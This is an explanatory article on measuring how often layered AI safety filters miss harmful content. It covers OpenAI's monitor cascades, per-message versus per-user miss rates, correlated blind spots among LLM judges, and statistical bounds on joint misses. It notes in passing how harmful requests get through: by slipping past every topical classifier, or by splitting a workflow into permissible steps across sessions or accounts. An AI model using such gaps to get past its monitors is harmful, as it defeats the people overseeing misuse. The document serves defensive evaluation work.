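# Estimating the miss rate of layered AI safety filters when their errors are correlated

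## What is the miss rate of a layered filter?

A safety filter is an automated check that examines one input to or output from an AI model at a time (a user's prompt, the model's response, or an action an AI agent is about to take) and either flags it or passes it. Companies that run large models usually put several filters around the same model, partly because no single filter is good enough and the better ones are too slow and expensive to run on everything. The miss rate of this layered filter is the share of harmful content that gets past all of the filters. It matters more than the miss rate of any single filter, but it is hard to determine, even for a company that built every layer and keeps the logs.

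Filters come in four main kinds. The simplest is a rule, such as a list of forbidden words or patterns. Rules take almost no computing power to run and anyone can read them, but they miss any wording their writers did not think of. A trained classifier is a model, usually much smaller than the one it guards, trained on examples labelled harmful or harmless. It produces a score, and the developer picks the threshold above which an item is flagged. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents classifiers built for production use at Anthropic that need less computing power and produce fewer refusals than the previous generation. A probe reads the guarded model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally on the way to its next word, instead of the text. A language model can also act as a judge. It receives a written policy and the item, reasons about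 whether the policy covers the item, and returns a verdict. Judges usually handle context best, but they are the slowest.

### The monitors around GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model in September, shows how these kinds are combined in practice. Every conversation with Astra goes through two tiers of misuse monitors, which look for dangerous help with biological and chemical weapons or with cyberattacks.

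The first tier consists of fast topical classifiers that only detect whether the content relates to either area. Some of them use the model's activations, and others are updated versions of the classifiers that guarded earlier models. If any of them flags the content, it goes to the second tier, a reasoning model that OpenAI trained for safety work. This monitor places the model's response in a taxonomy of threats and blocks responses in the high-risk parts. In higher-risk uses, the system also stops sending text to the user mid-answer when the activations suggest that harmful content is coming. A separate check then examines the content, and the answer either resumes or ends.

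The cybersecurity monitor that OpenAI described for GPT-5.5 in April 2026 had a single topical classifier in front of the reasoning monitor, and the activation classifiers were added with GPT-5.6 in July. In both versions, harmful content can escape in two ways. Either every topical classifier misses it, so it never reaches the reasoning monitor, or the reasoning monitor checks it and clears it. Adding a classifier to the first tier reduces only the first kind of miss, which is one reason the miss rate depends so much on how the layers combine.

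The monitors are also only one of several safeguards against harmful content. OpenAI trains Astra itself to refuse dangerous requests, and it may send accounts that reach certain risk thresholds to automated or human review. The most severe outcome is a ban.

### Counting misses

Suppose that 1,000 messages go through one filter, and that somebody knows the truth about each of them.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
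|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all items that are harmful, here 20 of 1,000, or 2%. Sensitivity, called recall in machine learning, is the share of harmful items that the filter flags, 16 of 20, or 80%. The miss rate is the share of harmful items that the filter passes, 4 of 20, or 20%. Specificity is the share of harmless items that the filter passes, 931 of 980, or 95%.

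The miss rate is easy to confuse with the share of passed messages that are harmful. Here that share is 4 out of 935, or about 0.4%, which can make the filter look better than it is. Harmful messages were scarce to begin with, so the share would have been only 2% with no filter at all. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide. This filter gives the right verdict on 947 of 1,000 messages, but one that never flagged anything would be right on 980.

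The end-to-end miss rate is the same fraction for the assembled system: of all the harmful items, the share that no part of the system stopped. It can be very far from the figure for any one part. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) has a stark case. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic biological risk, tested Astra's successor before its release in November. With the system-level classifiers switched off, an early variant rarely refused the requests in one of the benchmarks, so the model's own refusals missed nearly everything. Every variant with the full production safeguards refused the task. (After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all of the requests without help from the classifiers.)

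An end-to-end miss rate is defined only for a stated population of items. For example, a filter that catches 95% of blatant harmful requests and 60% of borderline ones misses 22.5% of a test set with equal numbers of each. The same filter misses 8.5% of the harmful requests in traffic where 90% of them are blatant and the rest are borderline.

The miss rate also depends on whether it is measured per message, per conversation or per account. This matters to OpenAI's case for its biological safeguards. OpenAI worries less about one response slipping past one layer because it hypothesizes that an attacker would need tailored help over many steps. With the 20% miss rate from the table, a user who needs ten harmful answers would get all ten about once in ten million attempts if misses were independent. But if misses depend on how the user writes, someone who gets past the filter once may get past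 it every time, and the miss rate per user is then close to 20%. A per-message rate can also understate harm. OpenAI notes that a user can assemble a harmful workflow from individually permissible steps, spread over several sessions or accounts, in which case the filters would have no misses when measured per message.

The miss rate also depends on the definition of harm, which can vary by user. OpenAI runs programmes that give vetted researchers some help with dual-use work (work with both legitimate and dangerous applications) that it blocks for everyone else. The same answer is therefore a correct pass for a vetted researcher but a miss for other users.

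### Why the number is hard to get

The table above assumes we know whether each message is harmful. In practice a developer sees only the bottom row: 65 flagged, 935 passed. Reviewers can read the 65 flagged messages and learn that 16 were harmful, but they don't know how many of the 935 were. The filter's sensitivity is 80% if 4 of those are harmful and 10% if 144 are, and the flagged messages look the same in either case. Users complain about false alarms, but a user who got what they wanted from a harmful request has no reason to report it. A miss therefore goes unnoticed unless an investigator or tester happens to find it, and the misses found this way are not a random sample.

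Reviewers could measure the miss rate directly by reading the messages that the filter passed, but harmful messages are so rare that this would take a large number of labels. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimates that, in traffic resembling real use, 99.9534% of the model's outputs would comply with the harassment policy before any other layer of protection was applied. To get this estimate, the company took recent conversations with identifying details removed, had the new model generate a new final reply to each, and labelled the replies automatically. The estimate implies about one violation in 2,100 outputs. If a filter then missed a fifth of the violations, a reviewer reading outputs at random would find one miss in roughly 10,700. Serious work on a biological weapon is presumably far rarer than harassment, and its reviewers have to be experts.

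Testing each filter separately and multiplying the miss rates doesn't give the miss rate of the layered filter, because filters err on the same items. Suppose the filter in the table is paired with another that also misses 4 of the 20 harmful messages, and either can stop a message alone. Multiplying their miss rates gives 20% of 20%, or 4%. But if both miss the same 4 messages, the pair misses 20% and the second filter adds nothing, while if they miss entirely different messages, the pair misses none. Each filter's own miss rate is 20% in both cases. OpenAI evidently has this problem in mind, since it trains Astra's biology refusals separately from the classifiers and the offline safeguards "to decorrelate our safeguards". This is a sensible precaution, but OpenAI's statement gives no measure of how correlated the safeguards still are, and separate training cannot do much about a message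 that is hard for any reader to recognise as harmful.

### What OpenAI's tests measure

The obvious remedy is to test the whole system at once, as OpenAI does for Astra's monitors with purpose-built cases. Some are borderline or plausibly high-risk conversations derived from real traffic. Others come from the company's investigations team, which wants to be sure the system catches them, and synthetic examples cover behaviour not yet seen in real traffic. Experts in biology and cybersecurity, along with OpenAI employees, validated the cases. The company reports how the two tiers perform together.

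This improves on scoring the tiers separately, as OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) did a year earlier. That card reported a recall of 96.0% for the topical classifier and 83.8% for the reasoning monitor. The classifier had to tell biology, harmful or not, from other conversation, while the monitor had to separate dangerous biology from the rest on a set of deliberately hard prompts. Because the two figures measure different tasks on different items, they can't be combined to give the share of dangerous biology that escapes both tiers. An end-to-end test avoids this problem because its result already includes the effect of any overlap between the layers' errors.

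OpenAI reported the results of such a test for GPT-5.6, whose monitors have nearly the same design as Astra's. In the model's July 2026 system card, overall recall was 94.8% in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity, so the monitors missed about one biology case in nineteen and one cybersecurity case in five. The card also gives separate figures for prompts and for the model's generations, which in cybersecurity were 74.9% and 79.8%. OpenAI does not explain how these combine into the overall figure. Most likely, a case counts as caught if either check caught it, since the overall recall is higher than both. If that is right, and if both checks covered the same cases, independent errors would have left about 5% of the cybersecurity cases uncaught. The reported miss rate is 19.4%, compared with 20.2% for the generation check alone, so checking the prompts as well added almost nothing.

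This kind of test is useful for showing that a new version has become worse, or that the system fails on a type of case its designers care about. It cannot measure the miss rate on live traffic, because OpenAI chose the proportions of blatant, borderline and synthetic cases, and the proportions in real traffic are different. OpenAI also does not report the number of cases for GPT-5.6, so readers cannot calculate a margin of error for the recall.

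It is unclear whether the test underestimates or overestimates recall. Hard cases lower the measured recall. For GPT-5, part of the reasoning monitor's test set consisted of attacks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed, which helps find weaknesses but gives a poor estimate of average recall. But the test set includes only cases that somebody noticed or imagined. It leaves out harmful conversations that no filter flagged and no investigator found, which a miss rate should count. This omission makes the measured recall too high, by an amount that can't be calculated from the test results.

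Results from an outside test suggest how much the choice of cases can matter. SecureBio's BioTIER test measures whether a model with its safeguards on refuses harmful biology requests and allows benign ones. In the results that OpenAI reports, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of its family, refused 66.2% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, and Astra refused 82.9%. Sol's rate is lower than the 94.8% that OpenAI measured for GPT-5.6's biology monitors, even though BioTIER also counted refusals by the model itself, which gave the system more ways to stop a request. Some of the difference may come from SecureBio and OpenAI drawing the line in different places. If only one of them thinks a request should be refused, answering it counts as a miss only by that one's standard. Without labels from both on the same requests, there is no way to tell how much of the gap comes from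 disagreement and how much from harmful requests that got through.

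## How do the layers' miss rates combine?

Overlap between two filters' errors can raise or lower the system's miss rate, depending on how the system combines their verdicts. A veto stack stops an item if any layer flags it, so a harmful item escapes only when every layer misses it. In an escalation cascade, a later layer checks only what an earlier one flagged, and the system stops an item only if both flag it, so a harmful item escapes when either layer misses it. OpenAI's topical classifiers and the reasoning monitor behind them form a cascade.

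### The same choice in medicine

Doctors who combine two diagnostic tests choose between the same two arrangements, and medical statisticians have studied the consequences for decades. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual names. Under "believe the positive", a patient counts as ill if either test is positive, which is a veto stack. Under "believe the negative", a patient counts as ill only if both tests are positive, which is a cascade, since one negative result is enough to count the patient as not ill.

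Many authors call these the OR rule and the AND rule, based on how the layers' flags combine. These labels can be confusing because a fault tree (a diagram of the failures that together bring a system down) shows how the misses combine. The veto stack, which is the OR rule for flags, is an AND arrangement in a fault tree because both layers must fail.

Medical writers also distinguish parallel testing, in which everyone takes both tests, from serial testing, in which the first result decides whether the second test happens. It is tempting to equate serial testing with the cascade. Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou (2024), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, keep the two questions apart: either rule can run in parallel or in series, and its sensitivity and specificity are the same both ways. Only the number of tests changes. Suppose the first filter flags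 65 of 1,000 messages. A cascade run in series then needs 65 further checks. A veto stack run in series needs 935, because the second layer has to look at everything the first one passed. This is presumably why slow reasoning models tend to sit at the end of cascades. (The equivalence does assume that the second layer reaches the same verdict either way. A language model that learns from its prompt that another filter has already flagged the item might not.)

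### The joint miss rate

Consider only the harmful items. Let m₁ and m₂ be the shares of them that each layer misses, and let J be the share that both miss. These three numbers determine how often each combination of verdicts occurs:

| | Layer 2 misses | Layer 2 flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 misses | J | m₁ − J | m₁ |
| Layer 1 flags | m₂ − J | 1 − m₁ − m₂ + J | 1 − m₁ |
| Total | m₂ | 1 − m₂ | 1 |

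A veto stack misses only the items in the top left cell, so its miss rate is J. A cascade misses everything outside the bottom right cell, so its miss rate is m₁ + m₂ − J. The two rates add up to m₁ + m₂, so if m₁ and m₂ are fixed, any change in J raises one rate by as much as it lowers the other.

Under conditional independence, where among harmful items one layer's verdict says nothing about the other's, J is simply m₁m₂. Phi (φ) measures the departure from that. It is the ordinary correlation between two miss indicators, each equal to 1 when its layer misses the item and 0 when it doesn't. A correlation is a covariance divided by the two standard deviations. The product of the indicators is 1 only when both layers miss, so its average is J, and the covariance is J − m₁m₂. An indicator with average m has standard deviation √(m(1 − m)). Solving for J gives

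J = m₁m₂ + φ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

Reliability engineers use the same formula for two components that may fail together. *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic* (Miralles-Dolz, Gray and colleagues, 2022) applies it to fault trees and points out that the correlation stays the same if both events are replaced by their opposites. The correlation between two filters' catches is therefore also the correlation between their misses, so a phi from a medical paper, which usually describes positive results, can be used in the formula unchanged.

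A positive phi raises J. This makes a veto stack worse, because more items slip past both layers, but it makes a cascade better. A cascade misses any item that either layer misses, so it misses fewer items in total when both layers miss the same ones.

*A joint meta-analysis framework for the accuracy of two diagnostic tests* (Hudak, Welton and colleagues, 2026) shows both effects in real data. It pools eleven studies of two ultrasound signs of Down syndrome, a short femur and a short humerus, each of which misses about 65% of cases alone. If the signs were independent, flagging a case when either is present (believing the positive) would miss 42%. With the dependence included, the estimate is 59%, so the second sign adds very little. Dependence lowers the miss rate when both signs are required (believing the negative), from 88% to 72%. The correlation is very strong (phi is about 0.73),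 as one might expect of two bones in the same fetus. The paper's other case, a clinical score and a rapid antigen test for strep throat, came out close to independent.

Separate figures for each layer don't determine J, however precise they are. In two of the eleven ultrasound studies, every participant had both tests, but each test's results appeared in a separate table. Hudak and colleagues note that such a study provides no information about dependence between the tests. The same is true of a system card that lists one recall figure per filter.

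### The Fréchet bounds and the largest possible phi

Even with no information about dependence, J can't be just anything. None of the four cells in the table can be negative, which requires

max(0, m₁ + m₂ − 1) ≤ J ≤ min(m₁, m₂)

These are the Fréchet bounds. At the upper bound, the better layer's misses all lie within the worse layer's. At the lower bound, the misses overlap as little as possible, which means not at all unless the two rates add up to more than 1. The ultrasound signs have miss rates of 65% and 66%, so their misses must overlap on at least 31% of cases. Every value between the bounds is possible. *Characterization of multivariate Bernoulli distributions with given margins* (2017) explains this by proving that every joint distribution with two given rates is a mixture of the two extreme ones.

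A veto stack's miss rate is at most that of its best layer. A cascade's miss rate is at least that of its worst layer and at most the sum m₁ + m₂ (or 1, if the sum is larger).

The bounds on J also limit phi. Putting the upper bound into the formula, with m₁ as the smaller rate, gives

φ_max = √( m₁(1 − m₂) / (m₂(1 − m₁)) )

The maximum possible correlation between two layers' misses equals 1 only if their miss rates are equal. Miralles-Dolz and colleagues give the example of two events with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2, whose correlation can lie only between −0.327 and 0.763. Entering a correlation of −1 into the joint-probability formula gives −0.123, which is impossible for a probability. An analyst who tests a range of correlations has to check first that each falls within the limits set by the two miss rates.

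The ceiling makes phi easy to misread. Fanshawe and colleagues analyse a stool test for bowel cancer that 1,309 patients took twice. Ten of the patients had cancer. The first test caught nine of them and the second caught eight. Working from the first test alone and assuming independence, one would expect the pair to miss 1% of cancers under the believe-the-positive rule. With an assumed correlation of 0.5 the expected figure is 5.5%. In fact the pair missed one of the ten, exactly as many as the first test had missed alone, because the second test missed the same patient. The observed phi was 0.667, which sounds as though it leaves some room for the second test to help. But 0.667 is the largest phi that miss rates of 10% and 20% allow, so the overlap was already complete. (With ten cancers this is an illustration and nothing more. The confidence interval for the pair's sensitivity runs from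 60% to 98%.)

*Measuring Dependence between Events* (2024) concludes from this ceiling that phi is not a particularly useful measure of dependence. That seems too harsh here, since the formula requires phi. But phi is a poor way to compare pairs of filters whose miss rates differ, and anyone who reports it should also give φ_max or J. Hudak and colleagues instead use the odds ratio, J(1 − m₁ − m₂ + J) / ((m₁ − J)(m₂ − J)), which is 1 under independence and can take any positive value whatever the two rates are.

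### An example with OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (July 2025) describes an early version of the cascade that now guards Astra. It had a single topical classifier with a recall of 0.960, followed by a reasoning monitor with a recall of 0.838. The GPT-5 card reports the same recalls. These figures don't describe current safeguards, but they are useful for showing the arithmetic.

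Suppose both figures were measured on the same harmful items. Then m₁ is 0.04, m₂ is 0.162, and the square root in the formula is 0.0722. The table gives the system's miss rate for several values of phi, first if the two layers formed a veto stack and then for the cascade that OpenAI built.

| Phi | Miss rate as a veto stack | Miss rate as a cascade |
|---|---|---|
| −0.09 (lowest possible) | 0 | 0.202 |
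| 0 (independence) | 0.0065 | 0.196 |
| 0.1 | 0.014 | 0.188 |
| 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.177 |
| 0.46 (highest possible) | 0.040 | 0.162 |

Both columns span 0.04, but that range matters far more for the veto stack than for the cascade. For the cascade, the independence figure of 0.196 can't be far wrong, since the true rate is at most 0.202 and at least about a sixth below the independence figure. Anyone trying to improve this cascade would do better to work on the reasoning monitor than to study the correlation. For the veto stack, the true rate could be six times the independence figure. Even a phi of 0.1, which many people would dismiss as negligible, makes the true rate twice that figure.

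For a given positive phi, assuming independence understates the joint miss rate by a larger factor as filters get better. With two layers that each miss 1% of harmful items, multiplication gives a joint miss rate of 0.01%, or one item in 10,000. A phi of 0.1 raises that to about 0.11%, eleven times as much. Very low figures for a veto stack therefore depend most on the independence assumption, and they are also the figures a developer would most like to quote. The typical size of phi for real filters has to be measured.

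Neither 0.196 nor 0.0065 estimates what ChatGPT agent's monitors missed in use. In the formula, m₁, m₂ and phi must all describe the same population of harmful items, but these two recalls, like those in the GPT-5 card, come from different tasks and items. OpenAI tested the classifier on prompts and generations chosen to represent production traffic, with synthetic labels for whether each was about biology. It then picked a threshold that gave a recall of at least 0.95, so the 0.960 partly reflects that choice. That recall is for biology in general, most of which is presumably harmless. The miss rate in the formula should be the share of dangerous biology that the classifier fails to recognise as biology. That share could be lower than 4% if dangerous requests tend to contain many technical terms, or higher if the people who make them disguise the subject.

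The monitor's test set was deliberately hard, as it was for GPT-5, and included borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk work. Biology experts labelled every example. A monitor should do better than 0.838 on a more ordinary mix of dangerous content, though by how much is anyone's guess. The range from 0.162 to 0.202 is no safer than the point estimate here. Fréchet bounds protect against an unknown correlation, but they can't repair miss rates that come from the wrong items. (The formula also takes the monitor's miss rate over all harmful items, including those the classifier would never have sent it, which is not the same as its miss rate on the items it receives.)

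The card also does not distinguish between the two arrangements. It describes the protections as defence in depth and states that an attacker would have to bypass the model's refusals and "all layers of system protection". That description is fair for the refusals and the monitoring system as a whole, since either can stop a harmful answer. But it does not fit the two tiers inside the monitoring system, where a mistake by either tier is enough to let a harmful answer through.

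### False alarms

Correlation has the opposite effects on false alarms. Let f₁ and f₂ be the shares of harmless items that each layer wrongly flags. The same formula, with its own phi, gives the share that both flag, which is the cascade's false alarm rate. The veto stack's rate is f₁ + f₂ minus that share. Positive correlation therefore raises the cascade's false alarm rate and lowers the veto stack's. In the ultrasound data, believing the negative (the cascade) produces false alarms in 2.6% of healthy pregnancies, compared with 0.4% if the signs were independent. Believing the positive (the veto stack) produces them in 9.7%, compared with 12%. So positive correlation raises the rate that each arrangement is built to lower, which is the miss rate for a veto stack and the false alarm rate for a cascade. The phi among harmless items may differ from the phi among harmful ones, so an analyst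 has to measure both.

Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, imagine an AI scorer that decides whether an attack on a model succeeded, and a second AI judge that checks the scorer's positives. The scorer has a sensitivity of 90% and a false alarm rate of 30%, and the judge has rates of 85% and 10%. If 5% of attacks really succeed, only 14% of the scorer's positives are correct. With independent errors, adding the judge raises that to 57%, but sensitivity falls to 76.5%. They warn that the gain vanishes if the judge repeats all of the scorer's errors. The bounds show that this can happen only if the judge's own false alarm rate is above 10%. At 10%, the judge can confirm false alarms on at most 10% of harmless items, so the share of correct positives stays above 28% however correlated the errors are. Two prompts to the same model could still lose the whole gain, because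 the second prompt's false alarm rate might prove higher than 10% when tested on the items that fool the first.

### More than two layers

The bounds extend directly to k layers with miss rates m₁ to m_k:

- Veto stack: the miss rate lies between max(0, m₁ + … + m_k − (k − 1)) and the smallest of the rates.
- Escalation cascade: the miss rate lies between the largest of the rates and min(1, m₁ + … + m_k).

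The gap between a veto stack's miss rate under independence and its worst case widens quickly as layers are added. Five layers that each miss 10% of harmful items would miss one in 100,000 if their errors were independent, but one in ten in the worst case. As a cascade, the same layers would miss 41% under independence, and anywhere from 10% to 50% depending on how their errors overlap. Adding a layer without changing the existing ones can never raise a veto stack's miss rate or lower a cascade's.

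Real systems mix the two arrangements, and the bounds apply one level at a time. Astra's topical classifiers form a veto stack, and their joint miss rate replaces m₁ in a cascade with the reasoning monitor. The system will miss at least as much as the reasoning monitor would alone, however many classifiers the first tier has. ChatGPT agent's monitors form a veto stack of cascades, because OpenAI ran the two tiers on user messages, on calls to external tools and on the final output, which gave the cascade several chances to stop one harmful exchange. It would be rash to multiply the miss rates of these successive checks, since the same two models made every check.

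With three or more layers, knowing phi for every pair is no longer enough to determine the stack's miss rate. For example, suppose three filters each miss half of the harmful items and each pair jointly misses a quarter, so every phi is zero. Multiplying the three miss rates gives a joint miss rate of 12.5%, but the actual rate could be 25% or zero with the same single and pairwise rates. It is 25% if the harmful items come in four equally common kinds, one that all three filters miss and three that only one filter misses, with a different filter for each kind. It is zero if all three filters catch one of the four kinds and each of the other kinds gets past a different pair. A veto stack can't miss more than any two of its layers miss together, so J measured for one pair is still an upper bound on the whole stack's miss rate.

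## Why do different filters miss the same items, and how often?

Filters can miss the same items even when separate teams build them independently. Software engineers found a similar problem in the 1980s, when they tried to make critical systems safer by having several teams each write their own version of the same program. The versions tended to fail on the same inputs. The main explanation, which applies equally to filters, is that some inputs are harder than others no matter who writes the program.

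### Items that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) modelled this idea in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. One way of building filters, such as fine-tuning a small language model on labelled examples, could produce many different filters. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen one misses the harmful item x. The average of θ over all harmful items is m, the expected miss rate of a single filter.

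If two such filters are built separately, both miss x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the harmful items gives the joint miss rate:

J = E[θ²] = m² + Var(θ)

Var(θ), the variance of the miss probability across items, is never negative, so on average the pair misses at least as many items as independent filters would, with equality only if every item is equally hard. Suppose two filters each miss 55% of a hard tenth of the harmful items and 5% of the rest, for an overall miss rate m of 10%, and their misses are independent within each group. Both filters then miss 3.25% of the items, more than three times the 1% that multiplying their miss rates gives, and phi, the correlation between their misses, is Var(θ)/(m(1 − m)), or 0.25. This correlation appears only when the two groups are mixed, so it depends on the traffic as well as on the filters.

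The result is an average over the pairs that the process might produce, and a particular pair can do better or worse. In 1989 Littlewood and Miller extended the model to two different ways of building, each with its own difficulty function:

J = m₁m₂ + Cov(θ₁, θ₂)

The covariance can also be negative. If the second filter in the example has the same rates but finds a different tenth of the items hard, the pair jointly misses 0.75%, which is less than if their errors were independent. This is the theoretical argument for combining filters that work in different ways, but the size of the benefit in a real system is uncertain. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), a review of the field, reports clear evidence that diverse software versions improve reliability, but no agreement on how much.

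### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. The students were told not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more random tests and compared the outputs with those of a reference program they trusted.

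The programs were very good individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed just under 1% of the tests. If failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed the same test about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two tests eight programs failed together. One Virginia program failed 323 tests, and one of the Irvine programs failed all of those tests too. If their failures had been independent, the expected overlap would have been less than one test.

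About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, the programs had to check whether three points lie on a straight line. The points do if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot one of the two cases. When the students were asked which parts of the problem were hardest, they gave answers that Knight and Leveson called surprisingly similar. In a follow-up analysis, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how the programs were developed would do little to reduce shared faults.

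Some advocates of multi-version programming attacked the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answers that critics had misstated what was done. The experiment covered one small program, written mostly by people with little professional experience, and Knight and Leveson had said they did not know whether the result would extend to other programs. It can't supply a value of phi for AI filters, but it is a good reason to doubt that training two safeguards separately is enough to make their misses independent.

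### Rules and judges on the same actions

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured joint misses in a veto stack of five filters that check an AI agent's actions before they run. One filter is a rule layer of 174 text patterns, and the other four are language-model judges (GPT-5.5 and three Claude models, from the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus lines). The test set has 1,119 actions, of which 560 should be blocked and 379 allowed. The other 180 deserve only a warning, and Yang left them out of both error rates.

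The rule layer missed 13.4% of the 560 harmful actions, and the Opus and Haiku judges each missed 10.5%. If errors were independent, the rule layer and the Opus judge would both miss 1.4% of the actions, and they both missed 1.3% (7 actions). The Opus and Haiku judges would both miss 1.1%, but they both missed 5.2% (29 actions), a correlation (phi) of 0.43. Phi was between 0.15 and 0.60 for the six pairs of judges, and between −0.04 and 0.04 for the four pairs of the rule layer with a judge.

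Using judges from different companies helped little. Yang later tested a judge from DeepSeek on two of the three collections in the test set. Its phi was between 0.27 and 0.44 with the other judges and 0.06 with the rule layer.

All of these figures depend on whether "review", a fourth verdict that passes the decision to a human, counts as a catch or a miss. GPT-5.5 returned it on 47 of the 560 harmful actions, and no other layer did so on more than 17. The figures above count review as a catch, which gives GPT-5.5 a miss rate of 1.4% and makes it by far the best judge. Counting review as a miss raises that rate to 9.8%, which is ordinary among the judges, and reduces the additional catches from using GPT-5.5 as a fourth judge from 21 to 13. Yang found five conclusions that changed with the counting rule, and all five were more favourable to GPT-5.5 when review counted as a catch.

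Which rule is right depends on whether a human reviewer is available. If one is, the judge and the reviewer form a small escalation cascade, and the reviewer's miss rate also matters. Yang had no data on human reviewers, so he reported every result under both rules. The figures in the next two subsections use the strict rule, which counts a "review" verdict as a miss.

### Multiplication-equivalent layers

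To compare stacks whose layers have different miss rates, Yang asks how many independent layers would do as well. Let g be the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates, which for two layers is √(m₁m₂). The number of multiplication-equivalent layers is

n_mult = ln J / ln g

If two layers err independently, J is g² and n_mult is 2. If they have equal miss rates and always miss the same items, J is g and n_mult is 1.

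When miss rates are unequal, n_mult is above 1 in the second case, which can mislead. Suppose one layer misses 5% of harmful items and another misses 50%, including everything the first one misses. The second layer adds nothing, yet n_mult is 1.62, because the joint miss rate of 5% is lower than g, which is 15.8%. Yang therefore gives each stack's floor, which is the value of n_mult when every other layer also misses everything the best layer misses, and n_mult is meaningful only relative to that floor.

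| Stack | Joint misses (of 560) | n_mult | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 35 | 1.32 | 1.05 |
| GPT-5.5 and Haiku | 31 | 1.34 | 1.07 |
| Three Claude judges | 32 | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| All four judges | 19 | 1.65 | 1.13 |
| Rules and Haiku | 14 | 1.86 | 1.01 |
| Rules and Opus | 7 | 2.09 | 1.06 |
| Rules and all four judges | 2 | 2.77 | 1.14 |

The rule layer with any single judge let through fewer harmful actions than all four judges together.

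A layer's own accuracy was a poor guide to what it added. For each of the four possible sets of three judges, Yang counted the harmful actions that the set missed and a new layer caught, then summed the four counts. The total was 86 for the rule layer and 22 for a fourth judge. Yang then gave the rule layer extra rules for cloud services, which cut its miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. The total stayed at 86 because the judges already caught the actions that the new rules caught. A crude list of 50 patterns added nine catches even though it missed 85.7% of harmful actions.

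The cloud rules also raised the correlation (phi) between the rule layer and the judges on the collection where the rules had the most effect. They removed misses that the judges did not share but left the shared ones, which became a larger fraction of the rule layer's remaining misses. Phi can therefore rise when a layer improves, even though the stack gets no worse.

### Did the rules and judges really err independently?

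Yang does not say that they did. That pair had only seven joint misses, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.5% to 2.6%. Yang also ran a test designed to establish near-independence, with limits set before collecting most of the judges' verdicts, and the rule–judge pairs failed it.

Another reason for caution is that Yang's test set pools three collections, all from the project that developed the rule layer. The project team tuned the rules on one collection. In another, it added a rule whenever an action exposed a gap, and kept that action in the test set. The rules miss about 6% of harmful actions in each of these, but 52.9% in the third, which covers cloud services and other areas the rules were not written for. When review counts as a catch, the median phi between the rules and a judge is −0.08 in the tuning collection but about 0.1 in each of the others. Pooling can hide a positive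 correlation when the collection that is hardest for the rules is not the hardest for the judges. This effect is the negative covariance of Littlewood and Miller's model, but here it comes from the mix of collections. The correlations of about 0.1 are not statistically significant, but even a phi that small can double a veto stack's miss rate, as in the example with ChatGPT agent's figures.

An outside collection of 558 risky commands gave a less favourable result. Every layer missed most of them, and the misses of the rule–judge pairs were a little under halfway from complete overlap to independence. The judge pairs were much closer to complete overlap, so the two kinds of pair ranked in the same order as before.

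The contrast between rules and judges also held when the model versions changed. When Yang collected the Claude verdicts again with older versions fixed in advance, the Sonnet judge missed 21 harmful actions instead of 95 (counting a "review" verdict as a catch), but judge pairs were still strongly correlated and rule–judge pairs still were not. This is some evidence that the pattern of correlation carries over between versions better than the miss rates do. However, the rule layer and the DeepSeek judge did overlap on harmless actions. Each raised 17 false alarms on 246 harmless actions, and six of these were on the same actions, for a phi of about 0.3.

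### Hard items or shared blind spots?

The judges might miss the same actions because those actions are hard to recognise as harmful, or because similar training gave the judges similar weaknesses. A developer could address the second cause by adding a judge with different training, but that judge would still have trouble with actions that are hard to recognise as harmful.

Yang tried to measure how much of the judges' excess joint misses was due to difficulty. For each pair of judges, Yang scored an action's difficulty by the share of other layers that missed it, then compared actions of similar difficulty to see how much of the pair's excess disappeared. When the score used only the other two judges, difficulty accounted for 53.9% of the excess if review counts as a catch and 61.8% if it counts as a miss. Adding the rule layer to the score lowered these figures to 31.8% and 48.1%. The actions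 were the same, but the rule layer's misses are a poor indicator of what is hard for a judge, so including them made the score less accurate.

The remainder is not a measure of shared blind spots, because it also includes any difficulty the score fails to capture, and a score based on two or three layers is coarse. The score can also count a shared blind spot as difficulty, since if all the judges share one, the other judges miss the action too. More actions of the same kind would not solve either problem. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards* (2026), which measured seven safeguards under attack, could not attribute their shared failures to particular pairs of mechanisms either.

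### Language models that make the same mistakes

Language models also make similar errors on other tasks, according to studies that cover far more models than Yang's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and the other with 349. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. If they had chosen among the wrong answers at random, they would have agreed 33% and 13% of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

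This statistic can't be applied to filters. It is calculated only from cases where both models are wrong, whereas the joint miss rate depends on how often both are wrong. A yes-or-no filter also has only one way to miss a harmful item, so two filters that both miss it always give the same wrong answer.

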